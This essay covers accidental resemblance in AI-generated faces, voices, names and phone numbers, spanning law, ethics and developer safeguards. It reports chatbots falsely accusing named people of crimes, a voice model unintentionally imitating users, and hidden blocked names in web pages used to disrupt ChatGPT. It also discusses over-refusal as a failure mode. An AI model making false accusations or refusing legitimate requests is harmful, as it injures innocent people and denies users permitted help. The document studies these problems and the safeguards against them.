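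A draft amendment to Denmark's copyright act, published by the government in July 2025, would ban publishing realistic, digitally generated imitations of anyone's appearance or voice without their consent. It covers ordinary people as well as performers, exempts satire and parody, and doesn't require knowledge. But the word "imitation" may not cover a coincidence, because in ordinary speech nobody can imitate a person they don't know exists. A Danish court would have to decide whether the word refers to what the producer did or only to how the result looks or sounds.

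### Who should have to prove it?

A claimant who has to prove everything will nearly always lose to a plea of coincidence, because the prompts and reference pictures are on the studio's computers. But if the producer has to disprove everything, every studio is exposed to complaints from chance lookalikes, and earlier estimates suggest that a typical invented face has many. Feng's critics accused her of complaining for attention, and some claimants will complain for that reason.

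What a court should infer from missing records depends on how often innocent producers fail to keep them. In terms of odds,

odds of use after the failure = odds before × P(no records | used) / P(no records | coincidence).

Suppose the rest of the evidence leaves the odds even, and 90% of studios that used somebody's photograph fail to produce records. If 60% of innocent studios also fail, because hardly anyone in the industry keeps logs, the last fraction is 1.5, and the probability that the studio used the photograph rises only from 50% to 60%. If just 10% of innocent studios fail, the fraction is 9 and the probability is 90%. These percentages are invented, but they show that the strength of the inference in the Beijing case depends on how commonly innocent studios keep records. A film company manager, identified by the pseudonym Zheng Wenjie, told China National Radio that studios now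 keep such records voluntarily, and wanted a rule about which ones they need. Without one, a court risks finding a studio liable merely because it kept poor records.

An honest studio could also fail when asked to reproduce a face. The same prompt gives a different face each time unless the studio has saved the number that fixed the starting noise. Many studios also rent their models, and the supplier may have replaced the version they used. It would be fairer to ask for records made at the time: the prompts, reference pictures, rejected candidates and model name. Saving these costs very little next to a budget of 30,000 yuan.

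Chinese courts already expect similar evidence from people claiming copyright in AI-generated pictures. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *Intellectual Property 2026* that judges have rejected such claims when the claimants lacked complete generation records or could not reproduce the output. A studio that wants copyright in its AI-generated characters therefore has to keep this evidence anyway.

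It is probably best to divide the burden of proof between the claimant and the studio. For an order to stop using the face, it should be enough for the claimant to show that people who know them recognize them in the output. Replacing a character can be expensive, but a studio that does so after a complaint admits nothing, and Feng's opponents managed it within weeks. For damages, the claimant would also need some sign that the studio used their likeness, such as a matching outfit or strand of hair. The studio would then have to produce its records, and a court could hold their absence against it. A studio with trade secrets could show the records to the court or an independent expert, which would have answered the objection raised in Feng's case.

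Even complete records from a studio can't rule out a leak. They can show that nobody typed the actress's name or uploaded her photograph, but only the model's developer knows whether her face was in the training data. The developer was not a party to the Beijing case, as Zhao Zhanling pointed out, so the court could not have learned from the two defendants whether the model caused the resemblance. The copyright rule in the September guidance would cover a developer. Extending it to faces and voices would let a court use the kind of retraining and matching tests described earlier to find out whether a drift like the one towards Xiao Zhan came from pictures of him.

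Much of this will still favour famous people. For the actress in Beijing, viewers' comments proved that people recognised her, but nobody will name the nurse under an advertisement for a dental clinic, so she would need her sister and colleagues to testify. Lawyers told AFP that someone like Qihai would probably receive little compensation, because an ordinary face has limited commercial value. Few unknown people therefore have a reason to pay for a lawsuit, and a studio risks little by copying them.

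## What is morally owed to people whom generated output happens to resemble?

Suppose a studio uses an image model to create the villain of a short drama, a carer who steals from elderly patients. The villain looks just like the nurse from the dental poster, although nobody at the studio asked for a real person's face and the nurse is not in the training data. The daughter of one of the nurse's patients sees the drama and asks for a different nurse. Somebody posts the name of the nurse's hospital under the video, and the hospital takes her off home visits until people stop talking about it.

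Her reputation, safety and income depend on what viewers believe and do, and viewers react to the face without knowing how it was made. These interests are therefore just as much at stake when the match is pure chance. Her interest in not having her photographs used without permission is not at stake, because nobody used them. It is less clear whether her interest in controlling how she is presented is at stake. Having to explain herself to people she sees every week is a real loss of control, but the studio never set out to present her.

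The best argument that somebody owes the nurse something comes from comparing her with a colleague who is a training member. Suppose the model reproduced the colleague's face as a thief in another drama, and both women lost the same number of shifts. If the colleague's lost shifts are a reason to take her face off the screen, the nurse's are an equally good reason to remove hers. The colleague can also complain about the use of her photographs, but that doesn't make the nurse's loss any smaller.

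This establishes a reason to help the nurse, but not a duty. Someone can also lose shifts because of a flood, and nobody owes them an apology for it. The studio owes her something only if it could have foreseen or prevented the loss, or can stop it now. It can certainly stop the loss once she writes to it. It is harder to say whether it owed her anything before then.

### Privacy when nobody copied anything

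Theories of privacy and likeness were mostly developed for people whose picture or information somebody had taken. *The Right to Privacy* (Warren and Brandeis, 1890) responded to cheap cameras and a press eager for gossip. English judges had stopped a photographer from selling a customer's portrait because he had broken his contract and her trust. That reasoning did not protect someone photographed in secret by a stranger, so Warren and Brandeis argued for a right against everybody, based on an "inviolate personality". Their simplest example was a private person's right to prevent public portraits of themselves.

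They also held that a publisher's lack of malice is no defence, since the injury is the same whatever the motive. This seems to help the nurse, but in the same passage they describe people as responsible for their *intentional* acts, and the studio did not intend its villain to portray her. The right they describe mainly protects private life, and the drama revealed nothing about hers. They left damage to reputation, which is most of what the nurse has suffered, to the law of libel.

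One could argue that the right should be extended again to cover generators, which can produce a portrait without a subject, much as the camera made it possible to take one without the subject's cooperation. But even a secret snapshot is a picture of someone, whereas Suchow and Gürkan themselves note that a synthetic portrait deliberately depicts nobody, though it may still contain somebody's likeness.

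Under Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, a flow of information about people is acceptable if it fits the norms of its social context. Young (2026), in *"Hollow Pursuits" and the Right Not to Be Simulated*, applies the theory to an episode of *Star Trek*. An engineer consults a colleague's technical records to solve a problem, which is a proper use of them. The ship's computer then builds a talking replica of her, and he becomes attached to it. His access to her professional work did not include permission for such a replica.

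Someone whose holiday photograph is used to train an image generator has the same kind of complaint. The nurse can't make that complaint about the villain's face, because no information about her went into it. The theory applies to her only later, when someone posts the name of her hospital and passes true information about her to a hostile audience. To complain, she will probably have to send the studio photographs and proof of identity. Using those photographs for training or for designing characters would violate contextual integrity, even though the original resemblance did not.

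De Ruiter (2021), in *The Distinct Wrong of Deepfakes*, judges a deepfake by whether the person would object to it, whether it deceives viewers, and what its maker intended. The nurse objects, and some viewers may be deceived, if only into thinking that she acted in the drama, but the studio meant no harm. These factors may not apply to her at all, however, because De Ruiter defends a right against the manipulation of digital data that represent someone's face or voice, and nobody manipulated the nurse's data. In a footnote, De Ruiter sets aside "avatar deepfakes", which use the faces of people who don't exist, as raising concerns of their own. The villain was made as an avatar, but to anyone who knows the nurse, it looks like a deepfake of a real person.

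De Ruiter's reasons for the right also apply to cases the right itself doesn't cover. People recognise each other by their faces, so someone who sees their own face in a degrading scene finds it hard to dissociate themselves from it. One woman whose face was put into a pornographic video described desperately wanting to say "That's not me!" The nurse could feel the same way, though in her case neither the face nor the behaviour would be hers.

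In *Deepfakes at Face Value*, Kirkpatrick (2026) considers a pornographic deepfake that no one except its maker can ever see or find out about. It seems to wrong the person shown, although it does not harm them. Kirkpatrick compares this to forging a cheque for exactly the amount that the account holder owes. The forger gets only what was due, but has taken a decision that belonged to the account holder. On this view, people have authority over whether their faces and voices are used as raw material for synthetic performances. Kirkpatrick grants that some readers will not share the intuition about the private deepfake, and offers the account to those who do.

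This authority explicitly does not include a right to prevent resemblance. A hobbyist may paint a celebrity from a photograph, and a customer may show a hairdresser a stranger's picture. The nurse therefore has no complaint of this kind, but her colleague does, even if nobody ever recognizes the colleague's face. It would probably not matter that the studio didn't know whose face it was using. Kirkpatrick treats the victim as wronged even in a version of the private deepfake where a lottery picks the victim from stored photographs and the maker never learns who it is.

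The colleague can therefore be wronged without being harmed, while the nurse's complaint depends entirely on the harm. A label that stopped people from connecting the nurse with the thief would remove most of her problem. But in Kirkpatrick's view, labeling a video as synthetic doesn't make it permissible to use someone's face without authorization, just as admitting to a forgery doesn't make the forgery permissible.

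### Nobody has a face to themselves

In the 1888 case about the customer's portrait, which Warren and Brandeis discuss, the photographer's lawyer argued that "a person has no property in his own features". The photographer lost, but twins show that the lawyer had a point. If each twin had an exclusive right to their shared face, each could forbid the other to appear in an advertisement, and unrelated lookalikes could do the same to each other.

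Giving a veto to everyone who resembles a generated face would also make such faces practically unusable. By the rough estimate given earlier, software would judge about 370 living people to be doubles of a typical invented face. Even if each had a 99% chance of agreeing to its use, the chance that all 370 would agree would be 0.99³⁷⁰, or about 2%.

The studio could not find these people to ask them anyway. Suchow and Gürkan point out that logo-design tools can compare a new logo with a database of existing ones, but that no such database is possible for faces. A register of everyone's face would also threaten the privacy of the people it was meant to protect. If nearly every realistic face resembles someone, no maker of realistic faces can avoid all resemblance, and it is hard to see how anyone can have a duty to do so.

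This argument is convincing for faces but fails for phone numbers. A working number normally belongs to one subscriber, so Fernando, the Spanish engineer who kept getting other people's calls, can claim his as his alone. Such matches are also avoidable, because a chatbot can decline to give a number it has not looked up, and some countries reserve numbers for fiction. Names are more like faces, since thousands of people may share a name.

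For faces, the obvious reply is that the duty concerns what people do with a face, rather than whether it resembles anyone. The expected harm from publishing a face is roughly

doubles × chance that someone recognizes one × chance that they act on it × damage done.

The studio can do little about how many people resemble a generated face, but it can affect the other factors that determine the risk. A face in a crowd scene may resemble as many people as the villain's does, but nobody loses work for looking like a bystander. The risk is greatest when a realistic face appears with an accusation that viewers will take as fact, as in a reconstruction of a real crime. The risk is lower for a clearly fictional thief, and a thief shown in a recognizable local hospital falls somewhere in between.

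The duty can't be very demanding at this stage, since stories need villains and a human actor in the part would have lookalikes too. But viewers can find a human actor's name in the credits, and the actor can confirm having played the part. A studio that uses a generated face has to provide some substitute, such as a clear notice that the character is synthetic and a contact address that somebody answers.

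### A tiny risk to everyone

Even with these precautions, someone will eventually lose their job because a generated villain resembles them. Whether studios may go ahead anyway is part of a general problem about risk, which philosophers have discussed mostly within T. M. Scanlon's contractualism. Scanlon holds that an act is wrong if any set of principles that nobody could reasonably reject would disallow it. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* (Endörfer, 2025) explains how this works when the outcomes are certain. Suppose killing Bob would spare ten million people some slight discomfort. Each person may object only on their own behalf, so the ten million discomforts can't be added together. Bob's objection to dying is far stronger than any one of theirs, so killing him is wrong.

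It is less clear what counts as a person's objection when nobody knows who will suffer. Endörfer's example is Jeb, an Amish farmer who never flies and loses an arm to debris from a passing aeroplane. Ten million people like him live under flight paths, and each had a one-in-a-million chance of such an injury, so the expected number of injuries among them was about ten.

Generated villains create a similar pattern. Suppose each villain has 370 doubles and one double in 10,000 comes to serious harm. The second number is invented because nobody has measured the actual rate.

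| | One drama | 100,000 dramas |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of people seriously harmed | 0.037 | 3,700 |
| Chance of harming at least one person | 3.6% | Practically 100% |
| Average risk to each living person | 1 in 216 billion | 1 in 2.2 million |

The *ex ante* view judges a practice beforehand and measures the strength of each person's objection as the harm multiplied by their chance of suffering it. Frick (2015), in *Contractualism and social risk*, defends this view with an example about vaccines. A virus will kill a million children unless they are vaccinated. One vaccine is certain to save every child but leaves each with a paralysed leg. The other gives each child a 999-in-1,000 chance of full health and a 1-in-1,000 chance of death. About a thousand children will die with the second vaccine, but it can be justified to each child because it gives each of them a better prospect.

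Generated villains are harder to justify than Frick's vaccine, because the nurse gets nothing in return for her risk unless she enjoys low-budget dramas. But her risk of one in 2.2 million is less than half of Jeb's, and people often accept such risks for other people's convenience. On the *ex ante* view, it is probably permissible for studios to generate these villains.

On the *ex post* view, the objection of whoever ends up harmed counts at full strength, even though nobody yet knows who that will be. With 100,000 dramas, somebody will almost certainly lose a job or receive threats. That person's objection outweighs any single viewer's interest in the entertainment, so the practice seems wrong.

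But much of ordinary life would also be wrong, including flying and casting human actors as villains, since actors have doubles too. Fried (2012), in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?*, argues that principles that do not allow any adding up of harms and benefits would rule out all action if people applied them to everyday risky conduct.

Endörfer limits the *ex post* view to foreseeable harm, meaning that at least one case is nearly certain. The suggested rule of thumb is a risk of 1/*n* for each of *n* people. But if the risks are independent, that gives only a 63% chance of at least one victim, while a risk of 5/*n* would give 99%. By either standard, no single studio in the table does foreseeable harm, because one drama has only a 3.6% chance of seriously harming anyone. Yet all the dramas together are practically certain to seriously harm someone. The *ex post* verdict therefore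 depends on whether one judges a single drama or the whole industry.

### Paying for bad luck

Compensation brings the two views closer together. Endörfer argues that even the *ex post* view could permit air travel if Jeb received enough to make up for his loss, since his remaining objection would no longer outweigh the passengers'. Supporters of the *ex ante* view can also favour compensation because it improves everyone's prospects.

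But Endörfer finds a weakness in the *ex ante* view. Suppose full compensation for Jeb's injury is $500,000. An airline could promise this to anyone who is hit, or it could give everyone under the flight path 50 cents now and nothing later. Beforehand, the two offers have the same expected value, and a rational, risk-neutral person would prefer a dollar now to either. So the *ex ante* view seems to allow the airline to tell Jeb, after he has lost his arm, that it has already paid him.

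One reply is that everyone still has a duty to help an injured man. Endörfer responds that if this help is as generous as compensation, the *ex post* view can permit air travel too, so the *ex ante* view loses its main advantage. If the help is less generous, Jeb gets a ride to hospital and little else, although others could easily do much more for him.

This objection seems right about Jeb but matters less for generated faces. If it took $50,000 to compensate for each serious harm, the advance payment would be about two cents for every person on Earth, which nobody could sensibly distribute. In practice, the choice is to pay the people who are harmed or pay nobody. Under both views, it is better to pay them, as long as the cost is bearable.

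An insurance fund could be too expensive for small studios. With the invented numbers above, the fund would need $1,850 per drama (0.037 × $50,000), a large share of a 30,000 yuan budget. If only one double in 100,000 came to serious harm, the fund would need $185 per drama. We would have to measure this rate to judge whether such a fund is reasonable.

Charging a studio that did nothing wrong may still seem unfair. Two studios might take equal care over their villains, yet one villain resembles people whose friends never watch the drama, while the other resembles the nurse. Thomas Nagel and Bernard Williams called this kind of difference moral luck. In Williams's example, a lorry driver runs over a child through no fault of his own. Other people rightly tell him that he isn't to blame, but they would think less of him if he accepted this at once and felt only what a bystander feels.

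The two studios deserve equal blame, and perhaps neither deserves any, but only the second has something to put right. Joel Feinberg gives an example that supports this. A hiker caught in a blizzard breaks into an empty cabin and burns the owner's furniture to stay alive. This is permissible, but most people think the hiker should still pay for the furniture.

The comparison isn't exact, because the hiker knowingly used someone else's property, while the studio took nothing from the nurse. A better reason for making the studio pay is that the harm is a cost of its business. It chose to put a realistic face on a thief and earned money from the result, while the nurse had no say and no way to protect herself. If nobody compensates her, she bears part of the drama's cost. This justifies compensating her for lost wages, but not punishing the studio or treating it as though it had stolen her face.

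### After the complaint

The disagreement about risk largely disappears once the nurse writes to the studio and shows that people have recognized her. Until then, the studio could say that her chance of being harmed was one in billions, but now it knows whom the villain resembles and what is happening to her. Whether we judge beforehand or afterwards, we are weighing her job against a few days of the studio's work.

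Replacing the face moves the risk to other strangers, since the new face will have 370 doubles of its own. But the new face has about a 4% chance of seriously harming anyone, while the old one is already harming the nurse. Replacing it is clearly better unless the complaints keep coming, and judging by the table, they seldom would.

The studio's obligation to the nurse depends largely on her double's role. If the character were a woman waiting at a bus stop, the studio might owe the nurse only a polite answer and a note that the character is synthetic. A duty to replace every face that anyone dislikes would again give lookalikes a veto. But the character is a thief, and the nurse's patients recognize the face as hers, so the studio should replace it, or at least suspend the episodes while it checks her evidence. It should also tell the platform and anyone else it has supplied with the character,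 and compensate the nurse for the wages she lost.

She should decide whether the studio publishes a correction. Her employer may need a letter explaining that she had nothing to do with the drama. But a public apology that named her would alert thousands of viewers to a resemblance they had never noticed.

A studio has to prepare for some of these duties before anyone complains. If it has no contact address, or can't edit an episode after release, it has made its later duties impossible to fulfil. It can't excuse itself by saying that it didn't know whom the face resembled if it also made sure that nobody could contact it to say so.

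The colleague is owed all of this. Because the face came from her photographs, she could also reasonably ask for its removal even from the bus stop, and she has a claim against the developer that put her photographs into the training data. But neither woman may know whether the face came from her photographs, which is a good reason to make the urgent duties the same for both and to take the face off the screen before asking where it came from.

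### Can a model owe her anything?

We naturally say that a model should not give out strangers' numbers or accuse people of crimes they didn't commit. Taken literally, this suggests that the model itself has duties. Something can presumably have a duty only if it can recognize a reason for acting, act on it, and answer for failing to do so.

An image generator clearly cannot owe the nurse anything, because she was not in its training data and it has no information about her to act on. A chatbot is a more serious candidate because it can follow a rule against guessing phone numbers, apply the rule to new cases and explain its purpose. Some philosophers would count this as responding to reasons, while others would say that responding to reasons requires understanding or concern that a chatbot may lack. That dispute is unresolved, but the nurse's claim does not depend on it.

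Even a model that could respond to reasons would be badly placed to answer for its failures. Complaints usually don't reach it. It has no money to replace her wages, and it can't withdraw an episode that a studio has published. It could apologize on request, but the apology would involve no sacrifice by anyone.

"What a model owes" is therefore best understood as shorthand for what people and companies owe. If a model should not present Fernando's number as a pharmacy's, its developer should train it not to guess numbers, the company offering it to customers should check whether it still does so, and a user should verify a number before passing it on. The shorthand is useful for describing how a model should behave without first settling who is liable when it doesn't. It becomes harmful if a company uses it to shift blame from itself to the model it released.

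The companies would still have their duties even if a future model had duties of its own, just as a hospital is responsible for supervising its nurses even though each nurse is also responsible for her own actions.

The figures for spread risk help divide these duties. A studio that makes one drama will probably never harm a lookalike, so careful use and a decent response to complaints may be all it owes. A developer whose model supplies the villains for 100,000 dramas can be practically certain that some of them will harm someone. It may also be the only party able to notice that the same face keeps appearing in different studios' work. The developer therefore has the strongest duty to act before anyone complains, even though it didn't choose the nurse's face or make the character a thief.

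## What can developers build into a model to protect these people?

Developers can intervene when they train a model, when they check its output, when they set rules for its behaviour, and after somebody complains. Researchers designed most of the available methods to protect training members, and few of these methods help outsiders such as the nurse on the dental poster.

### Limiting what training can store

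Some developers remove duplicate pictures before training, which makes copies rarer, and some use only licensed photographs, which at least gives training members a say. Differential privacy goes further, because it guarantees a limit on what one person's data can do. Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced the idea in 2006. A training procedure *M* is differentially private if

P(*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*) ≤ e^*ε* × P(*M*(*D*′) ∈ *S*) + *δ*

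for every set of possible results *S* and every two sets of training data, *D* and *D*′, that differ by a single record, such as one photograph. The number *ε* (epsilon) sets how much one record can matter, and *δ* is a tiny allowance for failure. The guarantee also covers whatever anyone later does with the model, including every picture it generates.

Suppose one photograph of the nurse's colleague is in the training data, and a model trained without it would produce her face by chance once in a million times for a certain prompt. If *ε* is 1, training on the photograph can raise that rate to at most 2.7 in a million, ignoring *δ*. If *ε* is 8, the limit is about 3,000 in a million, or 0.3%.

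Each limit is a multiple of the chance of a match *without* the photograph, which differential privacy does not lower. The nurse has no photograph in the data, so removing her changes nothing and the formula holds for her with *ε* = 0. Even this, the strongest protection differential privacy can offer, does not stop the face on the poster from looking like her.

The guarantee also weakens quickly for someone with many photographs in the data. If the colleague has *k* of them, *ε* becomes *kε*. With *ε* = 1 and 47 photographs, the average per person in CASIA-WebFace, the multiple is e⁴⁷, or about 260 billion billion, which is too large to rule anything out. To protect her as a person, the developer has to define *D*′ as the data without *any* of her photographs. That requires knowing which pictures show the same person, and the obvious way to find out in an unlabelled web collection is to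 run face recognition on everybody in it.

This kind of privacy makes it harder for a model to learn. In the usual method, the training program works out how each photograph would change the weights, shrinks any change above a fixed size, and adds random noise to the total. The noise hides each individual's contribution, but also much of what the model should learn. When Carlini, Nasr and colleagues tried the method on a diffusion model for small pictures in the 2023 extraction study, training failed altogether. A DeepMind team soon got much better results by training first on public pictures in the ordinary way and using the private method only afterwards, but this does not protect the people in the public pictures.

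In September 2025, Google released VaultGemma, a language model with a billion weights, trained with an *ε* of at most 2 for each passage of 1,024 tokens. Google detected no memorized text in its tests, but judged private models of this sort to be about as useful as ordinary ones from five years earlier. Because the guarantee applies to single passages, a phone number repeated across many passages, such as one in a much-quoted email signature, gets far less protection than one that appears once.

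Private training could even make things slightly worse for people outside the training data. The noise it adds obscures rare features first, so a face generator trained this way may draw more average faces, which resemble more living people. Nobody seems to have measured this.

### Checking what comes out

A developer can also let the model generate freely and screen the results. Copies are the easiest to screen for, because the developer already has the training data to compare with. GitHub's programming assistant Copilot, for example, has an optional filter that blocks suggestions if they match about 150 characters of public code. But Daphne Ippolito and colleagues showed in 2022 that memorized text can get past filters for exact matches with small changes of style. A filter for copied photographs would similarly miss a person from the training data shown in a new pose, and it protects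 only people who are in that data.

Screening a model's output for lookalikes would require a database with a picture of everyone the output might resemble. Suchow and Gürkan ruled out such a database as impractical and unethical. It is now less impractical, since Clearview AI, which sells face recognition to police forces, says it has collected tens of billions of photographs from the web. The ethical objection remains, and in 2024 the Dutch data protection authority fined Clearview €30.5 million for building its database illegally.

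Even a lawful register of everyone would be useless as a filter, because hardly any face would pass. Of the faces from Ji and colleagues' gap-seeking generator, 0.83% matched someone among 180,000 people it had not been set to avoid. If matches build up evenly at that rate, a register of *N* people would reject a share of

1 − e^(−0.0083 × *N* / 180,000).

| People in the register | Invented faces rejected |
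|---|---|
| 180,000 | 0.8% |
| 1 million | 4.5% |
| 15 million | 50% |
| 100 million | 99% |
| 8 billion | Practically all |

The real figures would probably be lower, because matches cluster around common-looking faces. A stricter threshold would also let more faces through, including some that would fool the nurse's patients. But the table suggests that a filter can work only if it covers a small part of the population, so somebody has to decide whom to include.

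Many developers start by protecting celebrities. Google's documentation for its Imagen models lists a filter for photorealistic pictures of famous people, and when OpenAI released GPT-4o's image generator in March 2025, it let public figures opt out of being depicted. A celebrity filter needs no private photographs, and it covers the people whom models are most likely to have memorized. But it can also reject many harmless pictures. A filter that used Amazon Rekognition, at the setting in Suchow and Gürkan's celebrity test, would reject about one invented face in seven. It would also leave nearly everyone unprotected, because Rekognition recognizes 8 million celebrities, or about one in a thousand people worldwide. (Suchow and Gürkan give the share as one in ten thousand, which is too low.)

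The alternative is to let people enrol. In October 2025 YouTube opened a likeness-detection tool to members of its partner programme, who earn money from their videos. Members who enrol submit an identity document and a short video of their face. YouTube then looks for their face in other people's uploads, and they can ask for a video to be removed. A tool like this can protect outsiders, because it flags a matching face whatever the reason for the match. A generator could also check its output against a million enrolled faces and, by the table's estimate, reject fewer than 5% of its pictures.

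But enrolment leaves out everyone who isn't eligible, hasn't heard of the scheme or doesn't want to submit a face scan. The nurse had no reason to enrol before she saw the poster. YouTube's tool also works only on YouTube, and Hongguo's pre-check tool is for producers of short dramas.

Celebrity filters and enrolment both need a list of people who must not appear. OpenAI took the opposite approach with GPT-4o's voice, restricting the model to preset voices recorded with actors and adding a classifier that checks whether the output still sounds like the chosen one. In its August 2024 system card (a safety report published with a model), OpenAI disclosed that in rare cases during testing the model had unintentionally imitated the user's own voice. It reported that the system caught every meaningful deviation in its internal tests. The early-2025 version of OpenAI's published rules for its models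 also included a section headed "Always use the [selected] preset voice", according to the list in Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*.

This avoids the database problem, because the developer needs only a recording of one consenting actor. A studio could do the same with faces by comparing every frame with the licensed reference picture and discarding frames that drift too far from it. That would probably have caught the male lead who came to look like Xiao Zhan, and it would work equally well if a face drifted towards that of an unknown outsider. It can't help if the approved face or voice already resembles somebody else's. If Google's account of the NotebookLM voice is true, the voice would have passed every such check, and David Greene would still have recognized himself in it.

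### What published rules ask of models

Some developers publish the rules they train their language models to follow. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) includes privacy among the rules that no user or business customer can override. The assistant must not provide private or sensitive information about people on request, "even if the information is available somewhere online".

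OpenAI's examples also treat needless refusal as a violation. An assistant should give a user the Toronto mayor's office number but not her personal mobile number. It should list estate agents in a Texas town with their contact details, and extract phone numbers from an alumni directory the user has uploaded. It should not guess the email addresses of a company's employees from the usual naming patterns and then test which ones work.

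These rules depend on what the user asks for, so they miss accidents like Fernando's. The customer who got his number had asked for a pharmacy's number, which is public information that an assistant should provide. A sentence at the end of the rule would have helped Fernando more: "When possible, citations should be used to validate any provided personal data." An assistant that followed it strictly would not give out a phone number unless it could cite a page that listed the number.

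The same version comes closest to mentioning accidental harm in its overview of risks. Under "execution errors", OpenAI lists sharing inaccurate and potentially damaging information about a person, and recommends expressing uncertainty and avoiding factual mistakes. That covers a false accusation, but it hardly fits a face or a fictional villain's name that resembles a real person's, since neither is a factual mistake.

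OpenAI has revised the Model Spec several times since. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the August 2026 update clarified how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises and added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits". Both changes could help prevent false accusations. If a user asks what Holmen was convicted of, for example, the assistant should point out that the premise is false.

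On October 29, 2026, OpenAI reorganized the document around five values, which it announced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. According to Newsroom America's summary, *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), minimizing harm includes accounting for the foreseeable consequences of a model's actions, and care includes attending to the circumstances of those affected. The nurse is affected, and someone like her is a foreseeable victim. But the summary describes new defaults on human agency and social norms and mentions no rule on accidental likeness.

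Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the new version "philosophically and practically similar" to the old one and complained that many of its new examples have obvious answers, so they teach little about hard cases. A pharmacy number that the assistant half remembers and can't find online would teach more than a request for a mayor's mobile number.

Anthropic relies more on its models' judgement than on specific rules. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company's Claude models should behave, asks Claude to weigh privacy against other values such as access to information. It also holds Claude to a higher standard for things it does without instruction than for things a user asked for. If a model accidentally gives a villain the name of a real dentist, the user didn't ask for that, so on a natural reading the higher standard applies. But the constitution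 has no specific rule about accidental resemblance, and a model can only apply the standard if it detects that the dentist might exist.

Policies for pictures, video and voices mostly restrict what users may do. OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 prohibit using someone's likeness without consent in ways that could make people doubt what is authentic. Google's policy forbids impersonating a person in order to deceive. ElevenLabs, which makes synthetic voices, prohibits cloning a voice without permission and blocks clones of some high-risk voices, such as political candidates'. The marketer with the dental poster has not knowingly done any of this, but OpenAI's policy could still apply once the nurse complains, because the marketer would then know whose likeness it is.

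OpenAI's 2023 system card for the image model DALL·E 3 describes something like accidental resemblance. An early version sometimes drew real public figures when the prompt named nobody and asked only for "a famous pop-star". OpenAI treated this as a fault to reduce, but its concern was limited to public figures.

### Habits that cost little

Accidental matches with real telephone numbers are the easiest to prevent. In North America, numbers from 555-0100 to 555-0199 are set aside for fiction, and the British regulator Ofcom reserves a thousand mobile numbers, from 07700 900000 to 07700 900999, for the same purpose. A model can use one of these numbers in a short story or a sample form. The 2003 comedy *Bruce Almighty* showed God's number as 776-2323, and people across the United States who had that number got calls asking for God. The studio replaced it with a 555 number for the home release.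 For web addresses, a model can use example.com, which has been reserved since 1999.

Reserved numbers don't help someone who needs to call a real pharmacy. In that case, the model should look the number up, check that the page belongs to the right business, and say so if it can't find one. Checking the business matters because a search could also have produced the mistake at the Australian bank, where two companies had the same name. Searching takes a few seconds, and a model that can't search will sometimes say "I don't know" when it would have remembered the number correctly. Emergency numbers and crisis lines should be an exception, since models recall them well and a delay could be dangerous.

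Language models tend to reuse the same few names in fiction, and varying them would at least keep the same people from sharing the villain's name every time. But an unusual name, unlike "James Smith", may belong to exactly one person. Film companies already deal with this by having researchers check a script's names against directories for the place where the story is set. A name is usually fine if several local people share it or if nobody has it. If the character is a dentist, the risky name is one that belongs to a single local dentist. A model with a search tool could run the same check before it names a corrupt dentist in a real town, or it could invent the town.

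Accusations need the most caution. Before a model states that a named private person committed a crime, developers could require it to find a source that contains the claim and to match a detail besides the name, such as age or home town, to the person the user means. Checking the source would help Keene, if he is right that Google cited an article that didn't contain the accusation. Matching another detail would help Battle, whose biography Bing merged with that of someone with nearly the same name.

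A model could also apply this rule too broadly. Tenants have good reason to ask whether a landlord has been convicted of fraud, and a model that refuses to discuss crimes by private people would protect the guilty along with the innocent. A better response would be to report what the model found and how likely it is to concern the same person. When the model finds nothing, it should report that without implying that the person has a clean record.

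All these habits help people whether or not they appear in the training data, because they work the same way whether the model is reproducing a memorized detail or making one up. They do little to prevent resemblance in generated faces. An assistant that writes prompts for an image generator could request a drawing of a villain instead of a photorealistic face, or vary the features it asks for, but it can't look up whom the result resembles.

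### After a complaint

In late 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT stopped with an error message whenever it was about to write the name "David Mayer". Several other names had the same effect, including those of Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, and Jonathan Turley, an American law professor. ChatGPT had earlier said falsely that Hood had gone to prison for bribery and that a student had accused Turley of sexual harassment. OpenAI had probably blocked their names to stop the false statements. OpenAI said one of its tools had flagged David Mayer by mistake, and soon lifted that block.

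Journalists looked for a David Mayer who might have asked for the block. One candidate was a theatre historian who died in 2023. A Chechen militant had used his name as an alias, and the historian had spent years dealing with the consequences of being on a US security list. Another was the environmentalist David Mayer de Rothschild, who said he had not requested it.

A block like this stops the false statement, but it also stops every other response that contains the name. A teacher with a pupil called David Mayer couldn't get ChatGPT to sort a class list. Anyone could hide a blocked name in a web page to disrupt ChatGPT when it read the page. The block also removes true information about the person and all information about their namesakes. If the name James Smith were blocked because of a false accusation against one of the roughly 35,000 Americans who have it, the others would lose out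 for no benefit.

A narrower filter would block the false claim rather than the name. A second model could read each draft answer and block only those that falsely accuse Arve Hjalmar Holmen of killing his children. The developer would have to keep a list of known false claims, and the filter would miss new ones about the same person. Having the model search the web prevents more false claims. The privacy group noyb noted that ChatGPT stopped calling Holmen a murderer once it began searching the web for information about people users asked about. But noyb also pointed out that the false information might still be in the model and could reappear when search is off.

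Removing personal data from the model itself, usually called unlearning, is much harder than filtering output. The GDPR normally gives a company one month to answer a request for correction or erasure, and developers don't retrain large models every month. Stanford HAI's *Data Privacy and Foundation Models* (2026), a policy brief, calls laws such as the GDPR "fundamentally incompatible" with how developers build these models. That seems fair for the weights but too strong for output, which developers can filter within days.

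Quick methods adjust the trained model until it no longer gives the unwanted answer, but the model may still hold the information, like the pruned image models described earlier. In 2024, Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues tested this by compressing language models after unlearning. Compression is a routine step that stores each weight less precisely so the model runs on cheaper hardware. With unlearning methods designed to preserve a model's general abilities, the share of the material meant to be forgotten that models retained rose on average from 21% before compression to 83% after it. The adjustments were so small that rounding the weights undid many of them.

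A more reliable method splits the data into parts and trains a separate model on each, so that the developer can meet a removal request by retraining only the models whose parts held the person's data. Again, it matters whether the developer has grouped photographs by person. If 47 pictures of the colleague are scattered at random over 20 parts, about 18 of the parts will contain at least one, and the developer has to retrain nearly all the models. Even a perfect removal could expose somebody else's details, as Borkar and colleagues found with email addresses.

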